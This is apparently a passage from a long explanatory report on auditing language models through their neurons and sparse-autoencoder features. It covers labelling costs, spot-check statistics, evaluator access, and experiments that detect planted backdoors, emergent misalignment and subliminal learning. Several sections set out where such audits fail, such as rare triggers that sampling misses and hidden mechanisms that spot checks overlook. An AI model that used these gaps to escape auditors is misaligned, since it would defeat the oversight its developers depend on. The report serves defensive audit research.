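Two methods gave the most stable rankings, but removing the rows they ranked as unimportant destroyed the model. An auditor's labelling method can likewise pick the same neurons every time she runs it and still be wrong.

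The researchers then looked for rows involved in refusing harmful requests. They traced which rows pushed the model towards complying with harmful prompts more than with harmless ones, and removed those rows to strengthen refusal. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the rows identified by relevance propagation raised refusal to 81% for prompts about hate and 93% for prompts about crime. Removing the same number of random rows from the same layers gave only 27% and 26%, so the choice of rows mattered. Removing rows ranked by average activation didn't strengthen refusal in any of the five categories of harm they tested.

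That last comparison is not quite a fair test of activation, because it ranked rows only by how active they were. Even a simple concept label would involve comparing activity on harmful and harmless prompts. The result shows that high activity is a poor guide to importance, but not how well a label based on a careful comparison of those prompts would have done.

The successful edits also raised refusals of harmless prompts that look harmful from 30% to between 57% and 88%, and the edits for hate and crime lowered the model's score on a test of mathematical word problems by 22–34 percentage points. Calling these rows "refusal rows" would leave out much of what they do.

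The two tracing methods' top choices of rows for refusal also overlapped by only 3–6%, yet both sets strengthened refusal. Eswar and colleagues therefore claim that each set is sufficient for the effect, but not necessary, since many other sets would probably work too. If the same is true of deception, an auditor could switch off every neuron she had linked to it, see the model become honest in her tests, and still not know whether other neurons could produce the same lies.

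## How many units must be labelled, and at what cost

Switching off the neurons an auditor already suspects tells her little about the rest. To rule out the rest, she would need a label for every neuron in the model, so the number of neurons and the cost of each label matter. Labelling is cheaper than one might expect. But even with every neuron labelled, she could miss the one mechanism she is worried about, which is a larger problem than the cost.

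### Counting the neurons

In most models every layer has the same number of MLP neurons, so the total is the number of layers times the number of neurons per layer. The Chinese developers Alibaba and Moonshot AI publish both numbers for their open models Qwen3-32B and Kimi K2. A neuron's positive and negative activations each need their own label, except in GPT-2 XL, where activations barely go below zero.

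| Model | Layers | Neurons per layer | Neurons | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 6,400 | 307,200 | 307,200 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 14,336 | 458,752 | 917,504 |
| Qwen3-32B | 64 | 25,600 | 1,638,400 | 3,276,800 |
| Kimi K2 | 61 | 788,480 in all but the first | 47.3 million | 94.7 million |

Kimi K2 is a mixture-of-experts model with about a trillion parameters. Each layer after the first has 385 experts with 2,048 neurons each. One expert processes every token, and the router picks eight of the other 384 for each token. The average routed expert therefore processes only one token in 48, so a labeller needs 48 times as much text to observe its neurons as often as those of a dense model, which uses all its neurons on every token.

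Nearly all of Kimi K2's parameters belong to these neurons. Each neuron has three lists of 7,168 weights, for its gate reading, up reading and output vector, which makes 21,504 weights in total. The 47.3 million neurons therefore account for about 1.02 trillion parameters. Anyone who knows a model's parameter count and the length of its residual stream can estimate its neuron count in a similar way. Developers of closed frontier models generally publish neither figure, so those models' neuron counts are not public.

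### What each step costs

Labelling has four costs: running text through the model, storing the passages that activate each neuron, writing the label and checking it.

Running 100 million tokens of text through Qwen3-32B would cost only about $36. A model needs roughly two computing operations per parameter for each token, so the run would take about 6.6 × 10^18 operations. A GPU that sustains 10^14 operations per second and costs $2 an hour would finish in about 18 hours.

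Storing every activation from that run would take about 330 terabytes at two bytes each, so labellers usually keep only the strongest examples. *Exploring Llama-3-8B MLP Neurons* describes a dataset with 32 snippets of 64 tokens for each neuron in that model. The full set of more than 14 million snippets would fit in about 6 gigabytes. With only these examples, an auditor who doubts a label can't check what else activated the neuron without running the text again.

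In July 2024, EleutherAI published prices for writing and checking labels for dictionary features, the units that a sparse autoencoder learns. The procedure is the same for neurons.

| Step, per million units | With GPT-4o mini | With Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Writing one label each | $160 | $3,400 |
| Quick check | $125 | $2,540 |
| Full simulation | $4,700 | $96,000 |

In the quick check, a model is given the label and picks which of five passages activate the unit, or which have the right words marked. Simulation requires a prediction for every token and takes about 30 times as much input. EleutherAI found a correlation of 0.61 between the quick scores and the simulation scores, so the quick check is a rough substitute. Five passages are also very few. EleutherAI drew 70 per unit for its own quick tests, and doing the same here would multiply the price by 14.

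These prices were much lower than those of earlier methods, which EleutherAI estimated would have cost about $200,000 for 1.5 million features, or 13 cents each. At that rate, the labels that OpenAI released for GPT-2 XL in 2023 would have cost about $41,000. OpenAI also found that scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanation, which adds calls for each neuron.

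The best-documented bill for a full catalogue of neurons is the one from Transluce. Choi and colleagues spent $15,951 on writing labels for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and $5,174 on scoring them, a total of about 4.6 cents per neuron or 2.3 cents per pole. The labelling model read about 51 billion tokens, because it wrote 25 candidate labels for each pole. Scoring all those candidates was affordable because the team had trained a small model to predict activations directly. It took 2,891 GPU hours. (The published total leaves out the first two steps, running the text and storing the examples.)

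Human labelling is far more expensive than automated labelling. The expert who wrote labels for comparison took about 3.6 minutes on each one. At that pace, labelling all 917,504 poles would take about 55,000 hours, or more than 27 years of full-time work.

Choi and colleagues computed most of their reported scores on the same passages they had used to choose the labels, which can inflate the scores. Testing every chosen label on fresh passages would have taken another 116 GPU hours, or about $200 at the rate they paid. To save that expense, they tested only 100 random neurons this way. The scores differed by only 0.04 on average, so skipping the full test probably did little harm.

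In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report a 55% cut in the cost of interpretation when labelling dictionary features in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model. They split each passage into eight segments and asked a model to predict whether the feature was active in each segment, rather than on every token. The resulting scores correlated at 0.8 with the token-by-token scores.

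The 55% refers to the text the checking model generates, and writing the labels costs as much as before. The overall saving therefore depends on how much of the total is spent on checking. If simulation cost 55% less, EleutherAI's GPT-4o mini total would fall from $4,860 to $2,275 per million features, a saving of 53%. At Transluce, scoring was only a quarter of the total, so the same cut would have saved about 13%.

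### An estimate for two larger models

Suppose an auditor wants a catalogue like Transluce's for Qwen3-32B or Kimi K2. The estimate below assumes that:

- writing and scoring cost the same per pole as they did for Transluce;
- Qwen3-32B needs 100 million tokens of text, and Kimi K2 needs 48 times as many;
- GPUs have the speed and price given above;
- the auditor keeps 32 snippets of 64 tokens for each pole.

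| Step | Qwen3-32B | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Running the text | $36 | $1,700 |
| Storing the examples | 40 gigabytes | 1.2 terabytes |
| Writing the labels | $57,000 | $1.65 million |
| Scoring the labels | $18,500 | $530,000 |
| Total | about $75,000 | about $2.2 million |

If the first row were wrong by a factor of ten, the totals would not change much. The larger total is under half a percent of $500 million, the annual revenue above which Illinois will require a frontier developer to hire an auditor, so cost is not a good reason for a company of that size to leave neurons unlabelled.

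Better labels could cost far more. At EleutherAI's prices, the stronger model cost 21 times as much as the weaker one. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on neurons before describing them. If this work cost a dollar per pole (an assumption, not a published price), labelling Kimi K2 would cost about $95 million. An auditor would then have to choose which neurons to study this way.

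The choice of labelling model can greatly affect how many features appear interpretable. Weng and colleagues treat a feature as interpretable if its explanation scores above 0.2. Explanations from QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, passed this threshold 43% of the time, compared with 72% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 80% for DeepSeek-R1. A team that used only QwQ-32B might have concluded that most of the features had no clear meaning.

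### Why a full catalogue can still miss things

In Cammarata's preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, about 2–4% of poles were not yet understood. That would be 65,000 to 131,000 of the model's roughly 3.3 million poles. At 3.6 minutes each, a person would need two to four years of full-time work to go through these poles, on which better tools have already failed.

Choi and colleagues found that as more candidate labels are generated, the average score of the best one follows a power law, rising quickly at first and then flattening towards a ceiling. Training the labelling model on its own best labels raised the ceiling, but a second round added much less.

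The poor labels aren't spread evenly either. In several layers, including 14 to 18, the scores split into a high group and a low group. A good average for the whole catalogue can hide a large group of badly described neurons in a layer that matters. An auditor should at least look at the scores layer by layer.

Labelling only the units that look relevant to safety saves money but makes this problem worse. Weng and colleagues wrote pairs of queries that differed in whether they contained a sensitive concept, and labelled the features that responded to the difference. This gave them 1,758 features covering pornography, politics, violence and terror. The method is sensible for studying those four subjects, but a feature involved in some other danger would not have been labelled. Weng and colleagues list self-replication and deceptive alignment (a model only pretending to share its developer's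 aims) among the subjects they haven't covered.

Labelled features can miss what a model knows, even within a subject they cover. Weng and colleagues asked their model 50 times about the main function of each of 20 adult websites, and tracked three features associated with such sites. For OnlyFans, the model usually identified adult content, but the three features were barely active. Other features that nobody had examined may have represented this knowledge. An auditor who relied on those three would have wrongly concluded that the model didn't know what the site was.

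A catalogue also depends on which texts the labeller ran the model on. Choi and colleagues used 65-token snippets of web text and the beginnings of chat conversations, cut off at 95 tokens including a standard opening. Texts this short are enough to label a neuron that responds to a word or a topic, but they can't show what a neuron does when an AI agent is an hour into a task and has just found that its tests fail. An auditor looking for deception may care most about situations like that.

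Now suppose that a model behaves dangerously only after a particular trigger, and that the trigger occurs once in a billion tokens of ordinary text. If occurrences are independent, the chance that a sample contains at least one is:

chance = 1 − (1 − rate)^tokens ≈ 1 − e^(−rate × tokens)

If a trigger occurs once per billion tokens, a labeller who samples 100 million tokens has about a 10% chance of seeing it at least once (rate × tokens is 0.1, and 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.10). A 95% chance would require 3 billion tokens. In a service that handled a trillion tokens a day, the trigger would appear about 1,000 times daily.

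Running 3 billion tokens through Qwen3-32B would cost only about $1,100, so a larger sample is worth having. But even if the sample includes the trigger, the labelling model may not receive it. That model receives only 10 to 20 of the strongest examples for each pole, and a single trigger passage will be among them only if it activates the neuron more than nearly everything else does. A deliberately planted trigger might also be a string of characters that never occurs in ordinary text, in which case sampling more ordinary text wouldn't help.

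### What a random spot check can establish

An auditor who can't check every label can check a random sample. If a share p of the labels is wrong, and she recognises a wrong label whenever she sees one, the chance that n random labels all pass is:

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn)

If a share p of the labels is wrong, the chance of finding no failures in n checks falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So an auditor who checks n labels and finds no failures can say with 95% confidence that less than about 3/n of the labels are wrong. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 300 checks and no failures, the bound is 1%. At 3.6 minutes per check, that takes 18 hours, which is very little time for a general measure of the catalogue's quality.

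For Qwen3-32B, however, 1% of the labels is about 33,000 poles. Suppose a hidden mechanism uses ten poles, all with misleading labels. The chance that her 300 checks include any of them is about 300 × 10 / 3,276,800, or one in 1,100, so she would almost certainly miss all ten even though her 1% bound was correct. To have a 95% chance of finding one particular bad pole, she would have to check 95% of the catalogue.

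A spot check can therefore support the claim that most labels are accurate. It would support the claim that a model has no hidden mechanism only if such a mechanism made a sizeable share of the labels inaccurate, and there is no reason to expect that.

She can improve her odds by choosing neurons that are active during suspicious behaviour or have low-scoring labels, but then the sample no longer represents the whole catalogue, so the rule of three doesn't apply to it. If her time is limited, she might check a few hundred neurons at random to find out how far to trust the labels in general, and spend the rest of her time on neurons she has some reason to suspect.

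### Who can get at the neurons

All these calculations assume that the auditor can run text through the model and read its activations. For a closed model, that depends on what the developer allows.

| Access | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Test behaviour |
| Activations on text she chooses | Write labels for what activates a neuron, and test them |
| Permission to change activations | Switch neurons off and see what happens |
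| Weights | Do all of this herself, and read output vectors |

Labelling can be done without access to the model's weights. Zaigrajew and colleagues designed LINE, their method for image networks, to use only the activations of the neurons under study. A developer could likewise run an auditor's text through its model and return the activations, while keeping the weights on its servers. That would mean transferring a lot of data, so it would be easier to let the auditor run her own code on the developer's machines and take away only the examples that activate each neuron most strongly.

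Until recently, outside evaluators often got much less than this. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), they often tested the final version of a model shortly before its public release. Apollo Research argues that this is too late for some of the worst risks, because a company may already have been using the model internally for a long time. Such late access would also leave an auditor little time to build a catalogue and investigate what it suggests.

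According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), frontier companies committed in September 2026 to giving outside evaluators employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment. Apollo Research welcomed this but warned that it might achieve little if evaluators lacked the necessary access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions.

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with the work led by Faculty, Accenture's AI business. Anthropic says its evaluators will be able to observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys models. The arrangement is voluntary, Anthropic pays for Accenture's work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators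 argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, including Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire, where Cammarata works. So at least one of the four has a direct interest in neurons and the tools to study them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the choices are good but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

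"Employee-level" access is a vague term because it doesn't specify whether an evaluator can record activations. Companies guard their weights closely, and an employee who can attend meetings and read internal documents may not have that permission. An evaluator who plans to label neurons should ask for it explicitly, along with the computing time to use it.

She may also have trouble publishing what she finds. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic said this wasn't true of all its discussions, and that it was still working out what evaluators could access. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that the information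 companies want to protect can include information needed to judge a model's risk.

A neuron catalogue is a clear case of that overlap. Its size alone would reveal part of a closed model's architecture, and its labels would show in detail what the model had learned. But if an auditor reports that 300 labels passed a spot check and has to leave out the model's neuron count, readers can work out the 1% bound on the error rate but not how many wrong labels that bound allows.

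## What auditors have found using neurons

Researchers have mostly tested neurons as audit tools on open-weight models, because anyone can download these models, study their neurons and publish the results. The most direct test so far is the second part of Shone and Dunlap's work, published on 23 November 2026. They used neurons to detect harmful text, change how models behave, and find hidden behaviours that finetuning (further training on a smaller, specialised set of examples) had put into a model. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than simple search methods, but usually less well than trained classifiers. They changed models' behaviour about as well as trained methods, and they helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours.

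### Choosing which neurons to use

Most tools for reading or changing a model's internal state need some training first: a sparse autoencoder has to learn its dictionary, and a probe needs labelled examples. Neurons need no extra training, but someone still has to choose a few of them out of hundreds of thousands. Shone and Dunlap used three kinds of evidence: the passages that activate a neuron most strongly, an automated description of what activates it, and the words its output vector promotes. The word list can identify a neuron like the one that promotes "John", whose automated description doesn't include the name.

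Either an AI agent running Anthropic's Claude or a simple similarity search then chose the neurons. A similarity search turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. Given a query such as "instructions for making explosives", it can return the neurons whose descriptions are closest to the query. This takes little computation, but the results depend heavily on how the descriptions are worded. An agent takes more computation but can weigh one kind of evidence against another. For instance, it can reject a neuron that has a promising description if the passages that activate it most strongly are all film reviews.

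The word lists come from the J-lens, short for Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in July 2026. (Neuronpedia, a public site for exploring the insides of models, features it among its releases.)

A Jacobian is a table showing how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. For a language model, the inputs can be the numbers in the residual stream and the outputs the scores of the possible next tokens. Multiplying the table by a vector then gives the approximate effect of adding that vector:

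change in token scores ≈ Jacobian × added vector

Here is the arithmetic for an imaginary model with only two numbers in its residual stream and three possible tokens, when a neuron adds the vector (1, 0.5):

| Next token | Effect of raising the first number by 1 | Effect of raising the second number by 1 | Effect of adding (1, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "John" | 2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| "Mary" | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
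| "tax" | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The word list for this vector would begin with "John". But at an activation of −2, the neuron adds (−2, −1), which changes the three scores by −5, −1 and +2, so it promotes "tax" instead. An auditor needs to know whether the activation is positive or negative before reading the list.

The approximation is most accurate for small changes. Later layers respond to the whole residual stream, so the same vector can have somewhat different effects in different prompts. Some concepts also have no convenient word. A neuron that helps the model track what the user hasn't seen yet could be very relevant to deception and still produce an unhelpful list of words.

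### Detecting harmful text

An auditor can use a neuron as a detector by running a passage through the model and treating the neuron's activation as a score. Shone and Dunlap compared this method with keyword search, similarity search and classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Interpretability tools should be compared with simpler methods, because they have lost such comparisons before. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a layman's guide to the field, reports that attempts to use learned features for practical work such as lie detection generally failed to beat simpler methods.

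| Detector | What someone has to supply | How it compared with neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | A list of words | Generally worse |
| Similarity search | A description or example of the harm | Generally worse |
| Trained classifier | Labelled examples | Usually better |

A neuron could identify violent requests more accurately than a list of keywords. For example, programmers sometimes ask how to "kill a child process", which means stopping a program that another program started. A search for violent words would flag the question. But a language model has to process the question as one about software in order to answer it, and its neurons can reflect this.

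A trained classifier has a different advantage because it learns where labellers drew the line between harmful and harmless examples. A neuron for poisons may fire on both a toxicology lecture and a request for help with a murder. A model can predict text well without having a neuron that draws the line where a developer's policy does. A developer with thousands of labelled examples should therefore probably train a classifier.

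Using neurons is more attractive when a new kind of harm appears and nobody has collected examples of it. An auditor could describe the harm, choose some neurons and start monitoring them the same day. She would still need a few examples to test whether the detector works. If she writes 50 harmful passages and the detector flags 45 of them, she can roughly estimate its hit rate, which is probably between 78% and 97%.

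False alarms are easier to measure than misses, because harmless text is plentiful. If the auditor runs 3,000 ordinary passages through the model and the neuron fires on none of them, then by the rule of three its false-alarm rate is probably below 0.1%. She can do this even when she has only a handful of harmful examples. But the estimate applies to real use only if the passages resemble what people send to the model in practice, including toxicology lectures.

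Harmful text is a sensible test case because annotators can usually agree on it by reading. The result doesn't carry over to harmful intent, which annotators can't reliably judge from the text alone. The reply "Every test I ran passed" would get through any filter for harmful text, even if the model wrote it to mislead someone. These results are relevant to catching people who misuse a model, but they provide very little evidence that auditors could use a neuron to detect a model pursuing its own aim.

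### Steering a model with a neuron

Steering means adding a vector to a model's residual stream while it is writing, in order to push its behaviour in some direction:

new state = old state + strength × steering vector

Researchers commonly obtain a steering vector by averaging the model's internal states over text that shows some trait, doing the same for text that doesn't, and subtracting the second average from the first. Shone and Dunlap used the output vectors of neurons instead, and these steered the models about as well as trained methods did. They describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector". The neuron adds its vector only when the context makes it fire, while a researcher steering with that vector adds it in any context.

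This result is better evidence for the labels than the detection result. Huang and colleagues found no sign that changing neurons in GPT-2 XL had the effects expected from GPT-4's labels. Shone and Dunlap successfully steered a model with neurons chosen from their descriptions and word lists, which suggests that the two together provide some information about what a neuron can make a model do. The word lists may explain much of this success, since they concern a neuron's effects, while GPT-4's labels concerned only what made it fire.

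An auditor could use steering to follow up a lead. If a neuron is labelled "concealing information", she can add its output vector and see whether the model becomes more secretive. If the neuron's activation rarely goes above 2 but steering has no effect below a strength of 20, the effect may have little to do with what the neuron does in ordinary use. To find out whether the neuron caused a particular evasive answer, she would do better to switch it off and run the same prompt again.

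The auditor could also subtract a vector to weaken the neurons that respond to signs of a test. A model that recognises tests might then behave differently, so this would be a way around one of the main weaknesses of behavioural audits. But subtracting any large enough vector can damage a model, and a damaged model may misbehave for reasons unrelated to tests. The auditor could repeat the experiment with random vectors of the same length and compare the results.

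### Finding what finetuning changed

Shone and Dunlap's third set of experiments comes closest to a real audit. They used model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a known flaw so that they can test whether an audit method finds it. There were three kinds:

- **Backdoors.** The model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in the prompt.
- **Emergent misalignment.** Training on a narrow bad task makes the model behave badly on unrelated subjects. In the best-known case, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025, the narrow task was writing insecure code.
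- **Subliminal learning.** A trait passes from one model to another through training data that seems to have nothing to do with it. As Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* summarises the original work, even well-behaved reasoning can make a model misaligned if a misaligned model wrote it.

These flaws are hard to find for different reasons. Behavioural tests easily miss a backdoor, although its trigger may be obvious in the training data. Emergent misalignment shows up in answers to ordinary questions, but it is hard to predict from the training data how far the bad behaviour will spread. With subliminal learning, reading the training data may not help at all, and an auditor has to know which trait to ask about. A method that could find all three without a list of suspected flaws would be very useful.

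Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in the finetuned model with the same neuron before finetuning. This is possible because finetuning adjusts the existing weights and leaves every neuron in its place. If a neuron's gate or up weights have changed, it may fire on different text, and if its output vector has changed, it contributes something different when it fires.

Researchers used the comparison to find the neurons behind the trained behaviour and to build auditing methods that find the behaviour from the weights. An auditor working from the weights doesn't have to guess what triggers the behaviour. For example, suppose finetuning changed most of a model's neurons by about 0.1% and 40 by more than 5%. The auditor could read the labels of those 40 in an hour or two, and if several concerned one company, she would know what to ask the model about.

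An auditor can reuse a base model's neuron labels only if they still help after finetuning. Shone and Dunlap found that finetuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining, the initial training on a huge amount of text. If finetuning had built the new behaviour from new functions, the old labels would have been least useful for the neurons the auditor most wanted to understand.

A neuron that changes a lot during finetuning isn't necessarily responsible for the flaw. Finetuning on insecure code also teaches a model to write more code, in a certain format and of a certain length, and some of the most-changed neurons may reflect only that. OpenAI researchers faced the same problem when they used dictionary features to study emergent misalignment. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) first finds the features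 whose activations differ most between the original and finetuned models, then tests which of them affect the misaligned behaviour. Auditors who use neurons also need to test whether the neurons they find affect the behaviour.

She also needs to know what the comparison looks like for a harmless model. Some neurons will have changed more than the rest, whatever the finetuning was for. An agent that expects a hidden flaw could probably interpret almost any 40 labels as evidence of one. Including a few models with no planted flaw, without telling the agent which they are, would show how often it does this.

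### A rival that needs no labels

WeightWatch, the method presented in *Watch the Weights* (2025), also starts from the difference between a finetuned model and its base version, but it finds traces of finetuning without examining individual neurons. It extracts the few directions that account for most of the change in the weights. While the model is running, it raises an alarm when the model's internal state points unusually strongly along one of them.

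In tests on 13 models with backdoors, WeightWatch flagged between 44% and 100% of the responses to prompts containing the trigger the first time they appeared, depending on the model, and wrongly flagged less than 1.20% of harmless text. Steering against the directions completely disabled the backdoor in nine of the 13 models. On three models trained to forget a subject, WeightWatch detected the supposedly forgotten material between 36% and 95% of the time, so it may be less dependable for a whole topic than for one exact phrase.

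These are strong results for a method that needs no labelled examples, but they don't make it a reliable alarm for rare events. If a trigger appears in one conversation in 10,000, a million conversations would include 100 with the trigger. WeightWatch would catch between 44 and all 100 of them, and at its highest false-alarm rate it would also flag about 12,000 conversations without the trigger.

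Neuron labels could help the auditor sort through those 12,000. WeightWatch can show that a conversation involves something finetuning changed, but not what changed. By checking which labelled neurons were active in each flagged conversation, she might be able to divide the conversations into groups, such as ordinary customer-service replies and a small, strange cluster about passwords, and read the password cluster first. It is an open question whether labels would save her much time compared with having a language model summarise the same conversations, but this would be fairly easy to test.

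### Tracing how neurons work together

Finding a suspicious neuron leaves the auditor with the question of how it produces the behaviour. Arora and colleagues, working at Transluce, built a way of tracing circuits made of individual neurons. They use gradients, which measure how much a model's output would change if some internal number changed slightly. In the simplest version of this approach, each neuron gets a score:

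attribution = activation × change in the output per unit of activation

If a neuron's activation is 3, and each unit of activation raises the score of the answer "Austin" by 0.5, the neuron's attribution is 1.5. One backward pass through the network gives the attributions of all the neurons, whereas switching neurons off one at a time would take 458,752 runs in Llama-3.1-8B.

Attribution also helps with redundant neurons, such as the three described earlier that each add 1 to the score of a misleading answer and look irrelevant when an auditor switches them off one at a time. Attribution to the answer's score gives each of them a value of 1, because it measures what a neuron adds to the score and not whether the final answer changes. (It can still mislead when neurons interact, since a gradient describes only small changes.)

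Arora and colleagues found that a circuit of about 100 neurons was enough to control which verb form the model chose on a standard test of subject–verb agreement. In their second task, which is more relevant to audits, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. This involves working out the state along the way. They found small sets of neurons that carried out particular steps, such as getting from the city to its state, and they could change the model's answer by steering these neurons.

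So neurons can reveal a step of reasoning that the model doesn't write down. An auditor would like to use them to check whether an applicant's nationality influences the model that summarises loan applications when it writes a harsh summary. That would be harder, because Arora and colleagues knew what the intermediate step ought to be. When the question is the capital of the state containing Dallas, a researcher can look for neurons related to Texas. An auditor doesn't know the hidden step in advance, and several different explanations might fit the same hundred neurons. Neither of the two tasks in the study involved unwanted behaviour, so the work supports using neuron circuits to follow up a lead but doesn't show that they would provide one.

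### Would this work on a real audit?

Planted flaws may be unusually easy to find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed that finetuning on a narrow subject leaves such strong traces that differences in a model's activations on the first few tokens of random text can reveal the subject. They suspect the cause is overfitting, meaning that the model has learned its small set of examples too closely, and they found that mixing ordinary text into the training data largely removed the traces. A flaw that develops gradually during months of varied training could also leave a much fainter mark, which is a concern both for their method, which uses activations, and for Shone and Dunlap's comparison, which uses neurons.

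Having the base model is also a large advantage, because anything wrong with the finetuned model probably came from the training in between. In a model organism, that training did little besides introduce the flaw. The training that turns a frontier model into a product also teaches it to follow instructions, refuse some requests, write code and use tools, all of which changes neurons. If 40 neurons carry the flaw and 50,000 have changed by a similar amount, a list of changed neurons doesn't help the auditor much. A developer could shorten the list by comparing versions saved a few days apart, which is one reason for outside evaluators to ask for these intermediate versions. Comparing a model with its base model can't reveal a flaw that the base model already had.

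Size is another difference. According to Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026), the part of the study on forgotten knowledge used public models and none of Anthropic's commercial systems. Inc. Russia's account of the same experiments mentions about 460,000 neurons, roughly the number in Llama-3.1-8B and about a hundredth of the number in Kimi K2. Shone and Dunlap did the work in a fellowship programme, and nobody has yet had time to repeat it. It was published on a blog that Anthropic describes as a place for early findings that don't warrant a full publication.

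These limits matter least when auditors use neurons as leads, because a backdoor found by following up a changed neuron is real even if the model was small or the guess was lucky. Shone and Dunlap's results give auditors of finetuned open models good reason to try neurons now, particularly when the base version is available. The case for using neurons as ongoing detectors is weaker. Trained classifiers usually did better, and the evidence comes from harmful text, where an operator often has enough examples to train a classifier. For detection, neurons look most useful as a stopgap while someone collects examples of a new kind of harm.

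Assurance would need a different kind of experiment, one that measures how often a method misses a flaw. AuditBench, which Anthropic released in March 2026, provides part of what is needed: a set of 56 models with implanted hidden behaviours. If an auditor using neurons found the hidden behaviour in all 56, and the models were treated as independent cases, the rule of three would imply with 95% confidence that her method misses no more than about 5% of behaviours like these. Passing the same test on twice as many models would halve that figure. However many implanted behaviours she tested, she could not infer how often the method misses flaws that arise by accident, unless she had some reason to think that the two kinds look alike inside a model.

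## Dictionary features as the alternative

An auditor can't choose what a model's neurons represent. If no neuron represents the concept she is looking for, or the one that does also fires for something else, a better label won't fix that. From 2023, most interpretability researchers worked instead with units they had trained for interpretability. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to express the model's activations as a sum of a few entries, called dictionary features, from a large dictionary.

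### How a sparse autoencoder works

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) uses a design with two layers, an encoder and a decoder. The input, x, is a list of numbers from inside the language model, such as the residual stream at one layer for one token.

1. The encoder computes a reading for every feature. It multiplies each number in x by a weight belonging to that feature, adds up the results, and adds a constant called a bias. Negative readings become zero.
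2. The results form the sparse code, a list with one activation per feature, nearly all of them zero.
3. The decoder rebuilds x. Every feature has a direction, which is a fixed list of numbers as long as x. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's activation and adds them all together, plus another bias.
4. During training, a loss measures how far the rebuilt x is from the original and how much feature activity it took. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss.

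In symbols, with e for a feature's encoder weights, d for its direction and f for its activation:

f = max(0, e · x + encoder bias)

rebuilt x = decoder bias + sum over all features of (f × d)

loss = squared distance between x and rebuilt x + λ × sum over all features of (f × length of d)

The last term is a penalty that keeps a feature at zero unless the feature improves the copy by more than it adds to the penalty. λ sets the strength of the penalty. Gao and colleagues used the same kind of penalty to pick out hallucination neurons, so the choice between two equally useful features can likewise depend on chance.

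The earlier example of two neurons that store three concepts shows what an auditor gains from dictionary features. The directions were (1, 0) for tax law, (−0.5, 0.87) for poisons and (−0.5, −0.87) for French. Suppose an autoencoder has learned these directions and uses them as its encoder weights, with biases of zero and a λ of 0.1.

| Passage | x | Activations (tax law, poisons, French) | Rebuilt x | Squared error | Loss |
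|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisons | (−0.5, 0.87) | (0, 1, 0) | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 0.1 |
| Tax law and poisons | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.43) | 0.25 | 0.35 |

For the poisons passage, the tax law reading is (1 × −0.5) + (0 × 0.87) = −0.5, which becomes zero. The poisons reading is (−0.5 × −0.5) + (0.87 × 0.87), or about 1. The French reading is −0.5, which also becomes zero. An auditor who saw only −0.5 on the first neuron couldn't tell poisons from French, but now only the poisons feature is active. For the mixed passage, the right two features are active, but only at half strength, and the copy is half as long as the original.

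### What the second network adds

Templeton and colleagues trained three of these dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized Anthropic model from March 2024. The dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, which is few enough to read. (The 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs per token are spread over all its layers, so the two figures aren't comparable.)

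The dictionary's reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. No feature represents the remaining variance, so it can't be labelled. That may not matter much for ordinary text, but an auditor can't be sure that the behaviour she is looking for depends only on the part the dictionary captured.

Many features were also dead, which Templeton and colleagues defined as inactive over a sample of 10 million tokens. The share was about 2% in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. The largest dictionary therefore had about 11.7 million live features and the middle one 2.7 million, so a dictionary eight times the size had only a little over four times as many live features. A feature for a trigger that appears once in a billion tokens would almost certainly count as dead too, since a sample of 10 million tokens has only a 1% chance of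 containing the trigger. Rarer concepts need larger dictionaries to get their own features, and auditors are often looking for rare concepts.

Feature dictionaries need many weights and labels. Each feature has a list of encoder weights and a direction, each containing as many numbers as the residual stream (5,120 in Qwen3-32B). A dictionary of 4.2 million features for that model would have about 43 billion weights (4.2 million × 5,120 × 2), more than the model itself, and would cover only one of its 64 layers. It would also need more labels than the 3.3 million that cover every neuron pole in the model. Smaller dictionaries need fewer weights and labels but have room for fewer concepts.

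The text used to train a dictionary also affects how well it works. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that dictionaries trained only on pretraining text did worse at a task involving chat prompts than dictionaries also trained on the model's own chat replies. A dictionary trained without text from long agent tasks could likewise miss what happens in them.

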